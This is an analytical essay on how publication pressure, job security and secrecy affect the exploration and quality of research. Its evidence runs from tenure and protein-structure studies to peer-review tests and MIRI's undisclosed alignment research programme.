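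Slow recognition probably isn't the whole explanation either. For patents held by listed companies, Hill and colleagues estimated value from how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Patents further from the inventor's earlier work were worth less by this measure too. Investors can misjudge an unfamiliar idea, but this measure doesn't depend on citations, which can take ten years to appear.

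Part of the penalty may lie in how a field treats newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes do worse if they are switching discipline, even before they have any reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. The letter might reassure a prejudiced committee, or better-prepared applicants might be more likely to get one. The committees had some reason for doubt, because switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate. Switchers were also no more likely to do exceptional work, so the study found no sign that a few great successes made up for the losses.

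Other evidence suggests that the pivot penalty is temporary. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' earlier and later work and found that those who had changed direction most saw the largest gains in citations. Both findings can be true because they cover different periods. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's last three years of work, so if a chemist moves into ecology, her first ecology papers count as large pivots, but those she writes a few years later do not. Their measure therefore captures her awkward first attempts, while a comparison of early and late careers includes the period after she has learned the subject.

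The second comparison also has weaknesses. *Become a better you* acknowledges that a scientist might gain citations just by entering a fashionable field, although the correlation held up in its further checks. Scientists whose early papers did badly also have more reason to change fields and more room to improve. Still, the comparison is consistent with the finding about professors whose new topics did better than their old ones after tenure.

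The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' study, praises the data but objects that the benefits of pivoting get too little attention. The reviewer also questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues still found the penalty when they repeated the analysis with 154 fields, so that objection matters less. The objection about benefits is harder to answer with citation counts.

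Citation counts miss several things that make exploration valuable. Borjas and Doran's data cover citations in a limited set of journals, mostly mathematical ones, and only since 2000. If biologists used a medallist's work on vision, the data would miss much of that use. A researcher who tries an approach and finds that it fails may save ten colleagues a year each but receive hardly any citations. A clumsy first paper in a new area can matter because it leads to better papers, which then get the citations.

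A low citation count still isn't evidence of exploration, because careless papers get few citations too. The most plausible explanation for the penalty is that people produce weaker work at first in a subject they don't know, and that unfamiliar readers make the gap look somewhat larger. Two years after a change of direction would be the worst time for a funder to judge a researcher.

### The people who never got tenure

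Everyone in these studies had already worked under publication pressure for years. The professors had published enough to get tenure, and the medallists had done some of the best mathematics in the world before 40. By then they had skills, contacts and habits that would outlast the pressure. The studies therefore show how researchers behave after the pressure is removed, and researchers who never faced it may behave quite differently.

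Selection by tenure committees could bias the evidence in either direction. Committees turn away people who do little work, so those who get tenure are probably more diligent than researchers in general. But committees also turn away people who spent six years on a hard problem without success, so the researchers most inclined to explore may have left before anyone could see how they would work once secure. Those who stayed had spent a decade learning to choose projects that lead to papers.

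The measurements add to the problem because, as in the Japanese study, they exclude the people who published least, whatever their reason. Tripodi and colleagues could sort papers into topics only for professors with at least five papers before tenure and five after, which left 8,963 of the 12,611.

A new alignment researcher on a four-year grant may have published very little, so her funder can't count on her having the work habits that professors have shown by the time they get tenure. She also has no established topic to fall back on if the new one fails. But she has less to unlearn, and she has to learn only one field instead of two.

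## How publication pressure affects quality, and what peer review catches

Supporters of insulation often add that researchers who don't have to hurry do more careful work. Testing this requires a measure of how well researchers did the work, separate from how much attention it got, and most fields don't have one. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found such a measure in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

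### How to grade a protein structure

A structural biologist usually starts by growing a crystal of the protein she is studying, which can take many attempts. She fires X-rays at the crystal, records the pattern of spots they make, and builds a model of the protein's atoms that fits the pattern. Most journals and funders require her to deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held seven structures in 1971 and nearly 150,000 by 2018.

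The archive runs the same checking software on every X-ray structure, and Hill and Stein combined three of its measures into one quality score. The first, resolution, is the finest detail in the X-ray data. A biologist can make out single atoms below 1.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), but their individual positions are meaningless above 4. The second, R-free, measures how poorly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the biologist set aside while building it. A perfect model scores zero and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63. The third is how often the protein's backbone bends at angles that real proteins rarely form, which usually means a mistake. None of these measures depends on the protein's importance or the biologist's fame.

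Hill and Stein also needed to know how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts available in advance, such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how highly cited the paper on its structure would be after three years. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough guide to what biologists thought at the time. Hill and Stein mostly compare proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th, called "promising" and "unpromising" here.

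### Why promising projects get rushed

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same project, and neither can see how far the other has got. More time improves the work but makes it likelier that the rival will publish first and take most of the credit. Let $P$ be the project's potential, $Q(m)$ the quality it reaches after $m$ months, $\pi$ the chance of finishing first, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the credit for coming first and second. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, each scientist chooses $m$ to maximise

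$$P\,Q(m)\,[\pi\,\theta_1 + (1-\pi)\,\theta_2]$$

Suppose a scientist can achieve 70% of the possible quality in six months or 90% in a year, and the runner-up gets half the credit. With no rival, she takes the year. Now suppose a rival is probably working on the same problem, so that she has a 90% chance of being first after six months but only 40% after a year. Publishing early is then worth 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so she publishes the lower-quality work at six months.

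In the model, a project's potential multiplies the payoffs from rushing and from taking more time equally, so potential alone gives a scientist no reason to hurry. Scientists rush promising projects because those projects attract more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their least careful work on the questions they consider most important.

The protein data fit this prediction. About 6% of unpromising structures were in a race that two teams had nearly finished, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher among promising structures. Biologists went from X-ray data to a finished structure about two and a half months faster when the structure was promising, but the quality of promising structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among projects by the same senior scientist, so it can't be entirely due to careless people choosing popular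 proteins.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size, which predicts difficulty well. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. But size doesn't capture every kind of difficulty, so they also looked for biologists who worked on similar proteins and had less reason to race.

### Biologists with less reason to race

Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural genomics groups have solved protein structures in bulk. They aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, so that other biologists can solve related ones more easily. They rarely write papers, but they deposit their structures in the public archive, where anyone can use them and software grades them. The groups are therefore largely free of publication pressure, but their work is still public and evaluated.

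| | Structural genomics groups | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| structures in the comparison | 4,219 | 16,215 |
| structures with a published paper | 19% | 83% |
| structures in a race | 3% | 8% |
| average time from X-ray data to deposit | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| time spent on promising structures, compared with unpromising ones | 1.8 months more | 2.5 months less |
| quality of promising structures, compared with unpromising ones (standard deviations) | −0.26 | −0.65 |

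(The last two rows follow from Hill and Stein's statistical estimates.)

Structural genomics groups and other researchers did about equally good work on unpromising proteins, where few people were competing. On promising ones, the structural genomics groups slowed down and the other researchers sped up. The quality gap between them was about 0.4 standard deviations larger on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, which Hill and Stein treat as the effect of competition.

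The groups also released their results about a year sooner on average. Other biologists usually wait to deposit a structure until they have a draft paper, whereas these groups often skip the paper altogether. Outsiders got usable results faster because the groups had a different duty that took less time to fulfil than publishing, whereas critics of insulation fear that researchers with no duty to publish will leave outsiders with nothing to judge.

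This is the closest available test of what insulation does to quality, but nobody assigned proteins to the groups at random. The groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins, and named an average of eight people per structure, compared with fewer than five for other researchers. The estimate removes the effect of hidden difficulty only if promising proteins are harder to the same degree for both kinds of researcher. The 0.4 figure is too high if the groups avoided the hardest promising proteins. But the groups' own quality also fell somewhat on promising proteins, and if that happened because they too cared a little about being first, 0.4 is too low. Hill and Stein consider the estimate conservative, which seems reasonable but depends on how the groups chose their proteins.

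The groups also had a clear task and a known method. The comparison shows that people can work carefully when they don't need to publish, but it is weak evidence about researchers who choose their own questions. Hill and Stein studied the pressure to publish first. A researcher who wants credit for a discovery may still race, even if she has a five-year grant and no duty to publish often.

### Asking scientists what they would do

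To test the effect of competition directly, Hill and Stein asked about 3,000 biologists who used the archive to imagine having preliminary results for a project. They told some at random that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. Among the 309 who answered, those told to expect a rival said they would take 11 months to finish, compared with 17 for those told a rival was unlikely. Those expecting a rival also planned 3.4% fewer checks overall, and 5–10% fewer of the more substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment.

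The planned cut in checks is much smaller than the cut in time. This may be because scientists don't like to admit that they would skip checks, or because they would do the same checks more hastily. Hill and Stein also asked researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, the same questions and found that competition shortened projects in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all.

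They expect the link between a project's promise and its quality to be weaker in fields where researchers disagree about which projects are promising. Structural biologists share much the same list of unsolved proteins. Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches are worth trying, so someone developing an unpopular theory probably has few rivals and little reason to rush. Racing is more likely on a popular topic, such as a new way to test the latest models, where several groups can spot the same opportunity at once.

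### What rushed work costs

Biologists often solve the same protein's structure again, and the best later versions closed about three quarters of the quality gap. But an improved structure usually needs a new crystal and experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the original work. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. In the meantime, drug designers could have had only a structure that was too blurred to use. About 35% of the structures from outside the structural genomics groups missed the usual resolution standard for drug design.

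Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. The upper figure counts nearly 55,000 repeated structures, whether or not they were better than the originals, and biologists must have had other reasons for repeating some of them. The lower figure counts only the roughly 19,000 that were clearly better. Racing may not explain all of those either, so the estimate gives only an order of magnitude.

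Structural biologists once had an informal custom that limited racing. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. It protected researchers from rivals without excusing them from publishing, so reducing the harm from racing doesn't necessarily require freeing researchers from pressure to publish. Hill and Stein don't recommend less competition overall, because competition also makes people work harder.

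### When money follows the number of papers

Governments and universities have sometimes made publication pressure explicit by attaching money to papers. In the mid-1990s, Australia began distributing some university research funding by a formula that counted graduate students, research income and publications. Linda Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it.

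Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), reported that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. Over part of that time, from 1988 to 1993, Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 developed countries in citation impact, and the gap to ninth place was still growing. Butler argued that a funding formula based on publication counts had encouraged researchers to write more papers of lower quality, and many people have since cited Australia as a warning against counting papers.

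However, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom repeated the analysis with more years of data in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017) and concluded that Butler's main claims were wrong. The dates already gave some reason for doubt, because Australia had dropped to tenth place by 1993, before the formula distributed any money. Universities might have reacted in advance, but a ranking can also fall because other countries improve. The Australian case is therefore weak evidence that paying for papers makes them worse.

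Some institutions pay researchers directly for publishing. Research Professional News reports that bonuses at some Chinese institutions have reached $165,000 for a paper in Nature or Science. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, examined submissions to Science from 2000 to 2009 and compared countries that paid such bonuses, including China, South Korea and Turkey, with countries that used other rewards. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011), bonuses increased the number of papers researchers submitted but had no effect on their success in getting published.

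The bonuses most likely persuaded people to submit papers that weren't good enough, most of which the journal rejected. This made more work for editors and reviewers. A funder that paid for every paper, wherever it appeared, would not have had this filter. But Franzoni and colleagues studied only one famous journal, so their results don't show whether the bonuses changed the quality of research in general.

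### What researchers admit to

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) surveyed academics in every field in the Netherlands for *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. It covered 11 questionable practices, which fall short of fraud but make research less reliable, such as citing only the studies that support one's view. Respondents rated how often they had done each in the past three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as frequent.

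Just over half of the respondents (51.3%) frequently did at least one of these things. The odds of doing so rose by a factor of 1.22 for each standard deviation of extra publication pressure they felt, after adjusting for field, rank and other factors. For an average respondent, that would mean a rise from about 51% to 56%. The association is clear but modest, and it could partly run the other way, since people who cut corners may blame the pressure they are under.

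One of the most common questionable practices was not submitting a sound study for publication because it had found nothing. Of the researchers to whom this applied, 17.5% did it frequently. Publication pressure might encourage this if journals prefer positive results, but a researcher with no duty to publish has even less reason to write up such a study. Freedom from publication pressure could therefore reduce some questionable practices while making this one more common.

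Gopalakrishna and colleagues measured outright fraud using randomised response, a technique in which chance partly determines each answer. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person did anything wrong, but the researchers can still estimate the total. They estimated that 8.3% of respondents had fabricated or falsified something at least once in three years. Publication pressure had no clear link to this. The estimated factor was 1.09, but anything from 0.75 to 1.59 would fit the data, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

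Respondents who thought reviewers would probably detect bad practice had about 0.6 times the odds of fraud, but their odds of frequent questionable practices were no different. If these associations are causal, publication pressure mainly encourages questionable practices, while the prospect of review mainly deters fraud. A grant that removed both the pressure and the review might then produce more careful work from most people and more fraud from a few. This is speculative, because a single survey can't establish cause and honest people may simply trust reviewers more.

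The survey also allows a rough comparison by job security. Full and associate professors reported less publication pressure than postdocs and assistant professors, averaging 3.7 on the seven-point scale compared with 4.2. But 48.9% of the senior group frequently used a questionable practice, compared with 52.3% of the junior group. Greater job security doesn't seem to change researchers' established habits much.

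### What retractions show

In *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) studied retractions instead of surveys, because the impressions and beliefs people report may not match what they do. A journal retracts, or withdraws, a paper usually because of misconduct. They compared each of 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with the papers printed just before and after it in the same journal. They did the same for 2,226 papers with corrections, which they treated as a sign of integrity because corrections of honest mistakes are usually voluntary.

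Fanelli and colleagues reasoned that if publication pressure causes fraud, people who publish a great deal should have more retractions. Instead, they found that authors with many papers and many citations were less likely to have written a retracted paper and more likely to have written a corrected one. Retractions were also no more common in countries where careers or university funding depend on publications. They did seem more common in countries that pay cash for papers, but this was statistically significant only when the researchers looked at papers' last authors instead of their first. Authors early in their careers were at greater risk of retraction.

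These results count against the idea that a productive career requires cheating. They are weaker evidence about the effects of pressure itself, because a scientist who easily publishes 15 papers a year may feel less pressure than one who struggles to finish two. Fanelli and colleagues acknowledge that early-career researchers may be under the greatest pressure, though they found no sign that this explained the pattern. They also couldn't separate a country's incentives from its culture and its rules on misconduct. The United States, for example, ties careers to publications but also has legal procedures for investigating fraud.

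Retractions also depend on someone noticing a problem and a journal acting on it, so a clever fraud, or one in a paper that nobody reads, may never lead to a retraction. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* argues that retraction figures mostly reflect how well science detects and corrects misconduct. The Dutch survey suggests that these figures may leave out a lot. Its estimate of 8.3% among 6,813 respondents comes to about 565 people in one small country, whereas Fanelli and colleagues had 611 retracted papers from around the world.

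Self-reports have the opposite weakness, because they can include trivial lapses and depend on who chooses to answer. Only about 21% of those invited completed the Dutch survey at the universities where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, warn that people often confuse how many researchers have used a questionable practice with how common the practice is. People may also judge others more strictly than themselves. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites reviews in which 2–3% of researchers admitted to misconduct, while 14–30% had seen it in colleagues. Part of that gap may arise because several people can witness the same case.

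The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a clear link between ordinary publication pressure and fraud. The Dutch survey linked pressure to questionable practices, which rarely lead to a retraction. The protein study supports this finding with a measure that doesn't depend on researchers confessing or getting caught. Hurried biologists stopped refining their structures too soon, but they didn't invent them. Similarly, an alignment researcher under pressure is more likely to run too few tests or play down a weak result than to make up data.

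### How many planted errors reviewers find

Journals try to catch careless work by sending papers to expert reviewers before publication. A researcher free from publication pressure who never submits her work loses this check, and how much that matters depends on how much reviewers would have noticed.

To test peer review at the *British Medical Journal*, researchers took three reports of medical trials that had already passed review, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers took part. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of the journal's reviewers examined each paper, and on the paper where they did worst, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

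Journals usually ask more than one person. If every reviewer independently had a 29% chance of spotting each major error, two would together miss about half:

$$(1 - 0.29)^2 \approx 0.50$$

and three would miss about 36%. In practice they would probably miss more, because some errors are hard for everyone to see and a second reviewer tends to find the same easy ones as the first.

Other tests gave similar results. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier study in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results of a fictitious paper didn't support its conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a study of real trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the places where important information was missing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined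 four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training them through workshops, mentoring and feedback made no difference to the quality of their reviews, though the estimate was imprecise.

Counting missed errors may make reviewers look worse than they are. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one can recommend rejection without listing the other eight errors. The planted-error trial also couldn't measure how many mistakes authors correct before submitting because they expect reviewers to look for them. The Dutch survey suggests that this expectation may matter, at least for fraud.

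These were reports of medical trials, which reviewers have detailed standards for judging. Reviewers of arguments about how a future AI system might behave have no comparable standards and may well miss more. Reviewers' suspicion of very novel proposals is another drawback of relying on them. The machine learning conferences that accept many alignment papers also have problems of their own.

A researcher who gives up journal review therefore loses a weak check, though still a useful one if nobody else outside her group reads the work. She could replace much of it by sending drafts to several competent outsiders with no stake in the result. The protein archive has a stronger check for errors that software can recognise. It tests every deposited model against the experimental data, even if the biologist never writes a paper. It can do this only because biologists have to submit their data.

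## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's years of unpublished research

Theoretical alignment research has no equivalent of the protein archive, so an outsider can judge only what a group chooses to show. From 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a policy of keeping most of its results private, and its researchers had several years of funding. MIRI and its largest donor publicly explained many of their decisions as they made them, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

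### A funder tries to judge the work

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its programme, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would think and decide, which MIRI hoped would become the groundwork for trustworthy AI. One topic was logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that take too long to check. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a very distant digit of pi should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Standard probability theory doesn't explain why, because it treats a reasoner as already knowing everything that follows from what she knows.

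Few people could judge the quality of MIRI's research, because it worked outside academia on problems that didn't fit an established subfield. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was considering a grant to MIRI and made an unusually thorough evaluation of its work. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers read four of them, with two advisers assigned to each, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

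Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought the five items together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time. This comparison was an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is a direct argument against leaving researchers alone.

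The comparison with a student is a little unfair to MIRI. The five papers were only part of its output, and Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly because Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, had collaborated on some of the older work. The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the neural-network approach that most AI researchers were pursuing.

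Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000. It made the grant partly because it thought its view of the research might be wrong, since qualified judges were scarce and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, preserve an unusual way of thinking in the field, and pay for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said it probably wouldn't continue beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

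MIRI was accountable here in Bovens's sense because it explained its work to informed people, they questioned it, and it lost a much larger grant as a result of their verdict. This didn't require MIRI to publish often, and two of the five items were unpublished.

### The reviews MIRI expected

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had told the funder that the outside reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) gives the odds on their verdicts that he had emailed before any of them reported back.

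| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| probabilities that respect logical links between claims | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| learning from patterns when the answers arrive late | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| a theory of approximate prediction (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| software that proves things about its own reasoning | 25% | 65% | 10% |

On average, he gave each paper about a 16% chance of a good verdict. The reviews were much as he expected. The paper on self-reasoning software clearly impressed its outside reviewer, reviewers disagreed about the unfinished draft, and the other two papers did not impress their reviewers.

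Soares expected reviewers to find the mathematics correct but not to see why anyone wanted it. In a note that the funder also saw in advance, Yudkowsky wrote that a difficult-looking proof was a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He predicted that the techniques that eventually make AI safe would have such simple cores that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that."

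If they were right, a funder can learn very little from a lukewarm review. Suppose reviewers praise 15% of such papers that make real progress and 5% of those that don't. A funder who starts with a 50% probability of real progress should lower it to about 47% after a lukewarm review, but raise it to 75% after a favourable one.

Any group can predict that experts won't appreciate its work. Soares's accurate forecasts don't show that the papers had value, because someone who knew they were worthless could have made the same forecasts. Open Philanthropy recognized this problem, noting that MIRI expected a cool reception "whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress". It went ahead with the test because it couldn't think of a better one.

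MIRI still benefited from review. Soares agreed that one paper needed natural examples, and he accepted an adviser's correction to something he had written about probability theory. Another reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares's reply described a clearly exploratory strategy. He said MIRI looked for questions that established methods didn't suit, in the hope that some deep problems were merely neglected and not especially hard.

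The fifth item in 2016 had been an early result on logical induction, a method that grew out of MIRI's attempts to combine the first two papers in the table. No outside reviewer saw it then, because MIRI hadn't written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The favourable review came a year later, once the result was public, from a machine learning researcher whom others in that field regarded as outstanding. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support early, with $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups in the field. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

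The enthusiastic review was informative because Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited, though one such review is weak evidence if a funder keeps asking until it gets one. MIRI could get this review only by releasing the result.

### The case for keeping results inside

By then MIRI had begun a new set of projects, which remained its largest focus until 2020. Nate Soares (2018) outlined them in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, without the technical details. The most ambitious was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, in which a program adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to improve its answers. Soares thought that systems made by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. He wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand from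 the start. He expected most outsiders to see no practical interest in the work. He wrote that nobody on the team expected it "to die soon".

The same post announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay within MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

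Soares argued, in part, for insulating research from publication pressure. He said that explaining ideas takes time away from research, and that people who have to defend half-formed intuitions to a wide audience keep translating them into terms the audience already knows. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but couldn't put his intuitions into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares saw little point in pressing MIRI's unfinished ideas on people who could wait for a clearer version.

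The example works less well as an argument for secrecy. In Soares's own account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes within his own institution, the discovery would have depended on someone there having Maxwell's ability.

Soares also feared that MIRI's insights might speed up AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, whether or not they are safe. He gave two examples of how the insights could turn out. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and whoever discovers something like it should tell everyone. Probability theory, by contrast, turned out to be central to the invention of machine learning. Soares didn't know which of these MIRI's results would resemble and thought it might take five or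 ten years to find out, so he preferred to wait.

His most original argument was that this fear inhibits researchers' thinking. He reported that people at MIRI, himself included, flinched away from ideas that might be unsafe to share, before they had worked out whether the ideas were any good. MIRI tried closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing said would leave the room without a long and tedious process. Researchers said afterwards that they had thought more freely there and taken their brainstorming further.

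A long grant with no duty to publish would not have had the same effect, since a researcher who might publish one day can still worry about what readers will do with the idea. If Soares was right, secrecy can increase exploration in a way that removing the pressure to publish can't on its own. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few people who knew what the retreats were for, and they reported having more ideas but didn't say the ideas were better.

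### What Soares expected it to cost

Soares openly acknowledged the drawbacks of secrecy. MIRI would have more trouble finding and assessing recruits. Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also be a nuisance. He planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment, wasn't very worried about slowing other people down, and thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. He was betting that faster research would outweigh these drawbacks.

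He also explained why MIRI hadn't kept its research secret years before. Outreach had once seemed a better use of its talents, and money had been scarcer. By 2018 the money that freed MIRI from pressure also let it do so, even though secrecy made it harder to fund.

The financial cost seems not to have arrived, at least with the largest donor.

| Grant from Open Philanthropy | Amount | Length | Stated basis for the amount |
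|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | a review of five papers or results |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | three years | mainly one strong review of logical induction |
| February 2019, with a later top-up | $2.65 million | two years | a committee's combined judgements |
| April 2020 | $7.70 million | two years | a committee's combined judgements |

MIRI (2020) said when it announced the last of these grants that Open Philanthropy's support came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

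In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said it would want a stronger case within two or three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the notice of the first grant under the new policy, gives no new assessment of the research. Open Philanthropy wrote there that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had settled the amount. Its 2020 notice repeats this almost word for word. Committee members may have seen unpublished work, or trusted someone who had, but anyone who relied on Open Philanthropy to check MIRI could no longer tell whether it had done so.

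Smaller donors had to rely on Soares's account of the research. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) asked the public for $1 million. Its research team was about to reach 20 people, and it planned to hire around ten more by the end of 2021. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than he expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. As an example, he said he had noticed that one branch of mathematics, order theory, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results to show, and predicted some "before too long".

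Mathematicians often feel this way when they are making progress. But people can also feel it while tidying up a theory that doesn't work, and nobody outside the institute could tell which was happening.

### The programme ends

A year later, in the December 2020 update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The project was also moving too slowly. Soares thought the field was working against a deadline, so such a project was worth dropping even if it might have succeeded eventually.

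Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the projects, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI spent around $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Those sums cover all its activities, so the failed programme cost less, but outsiders cannot tell how much less.

MIRI partly credited the pandemic for the decision. Many of its researchers had moved to quieter places and were living and working together. They reported that they got feedback faster and changed course more often. The biggest change was the move away from the 2017 projects. Close colleagues seem to have supplied the early feedback that exploration needs in Manso's model.

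After this, MIRI spent two years looking for better plans. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this a major shift, although some technical research continued. A shortage of money doesn't seem to have forced the change, since at the end of that year MIRI (2024) had just over two years of reserves and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser.

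Not everyone agreed with the new strategy. In a footnote to the announcement, a staff member argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. One commenter thought the pessimism was premature because, by their count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. Many of those people shared the same assumptions, so the commenter considered their failures weak evidence about whether the problem could be solved.

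Secrecy makes that disagreement harder to settle. MIRI supports its call for a halt partly by pointing to how little progress alignment research has made, "including at MIRI". How much its own failed programme adds to the argument depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. The failure is some evidence that alignment is very difficult if able people worked hard on a sound plan, but hardly any if they managed the project badly. Neither the politicians MIRI asks to stop a whole industry nor other alignment researchers can find out which it was.

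### Did the researchers explore?

Supporters of insulating researchers from publication pressure can cite much of this history. The researchers took on a problem that almost nobody else would work on, since most of the field assumed that advanced AI would come from gradient descent. They stopped after about three years, even though they had received a large two-year grant only months earlier and there was no public sign that anyone had told them to stop. They told their donors plainly that the approach had failed, and they put off asking for more money until they had a plan they could defend.

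This was in character for MIRI, which has changed its plans several times. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and his co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would make the AI more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. Later it concentrated on building a community, then on Agent Foundations, then on the 2017 projects and finally on policy.

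However, the people who judged that the programme had failed were the same people who had judged it promising. An outside expert might have found a flaw in the theory in 2018 and saved MIRI two years, or told the researchers in 2020 that she knew how to get around the obstacle. Soares's reasoning also took deadlines into account, and someone who expected to have 30 more years might have carried on despite the same results. So the decision to stop shows that MIRI could change its mind, but not that it did so at the right time or for the right reason.

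The failure itself is weak evidence against seclusion. Suppose a project like this has a 10% chance of success under ordinary scrutiny and a 20% chance in seclusion. Seclusion doubles its chance of success, but the project still fails four times in five.

### What outsiders lost

Critics have a stronger case on what happened afterwards. The three possible causes Soares gave cover most of the ways any research project can fail. Another group that wanted to replace gradient descent would not know which ideas MIRI had tried or how far it got with them. Everybody else saw only one paragraph about the result, and the benefit that Kummerfeld and Zollman expect from risky trials depends on others seeing how they turn out.

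Fear of aiding capabilities is a good reason to withhold a method that works or might work, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold an explanation of why a method failed. Soares could answer that some staff were still trying to save the project, and that a failed attempt may contain an insight that someone else could misuse. Both points are fair, but together they would justify staying silent about almost any failure indefinitely.

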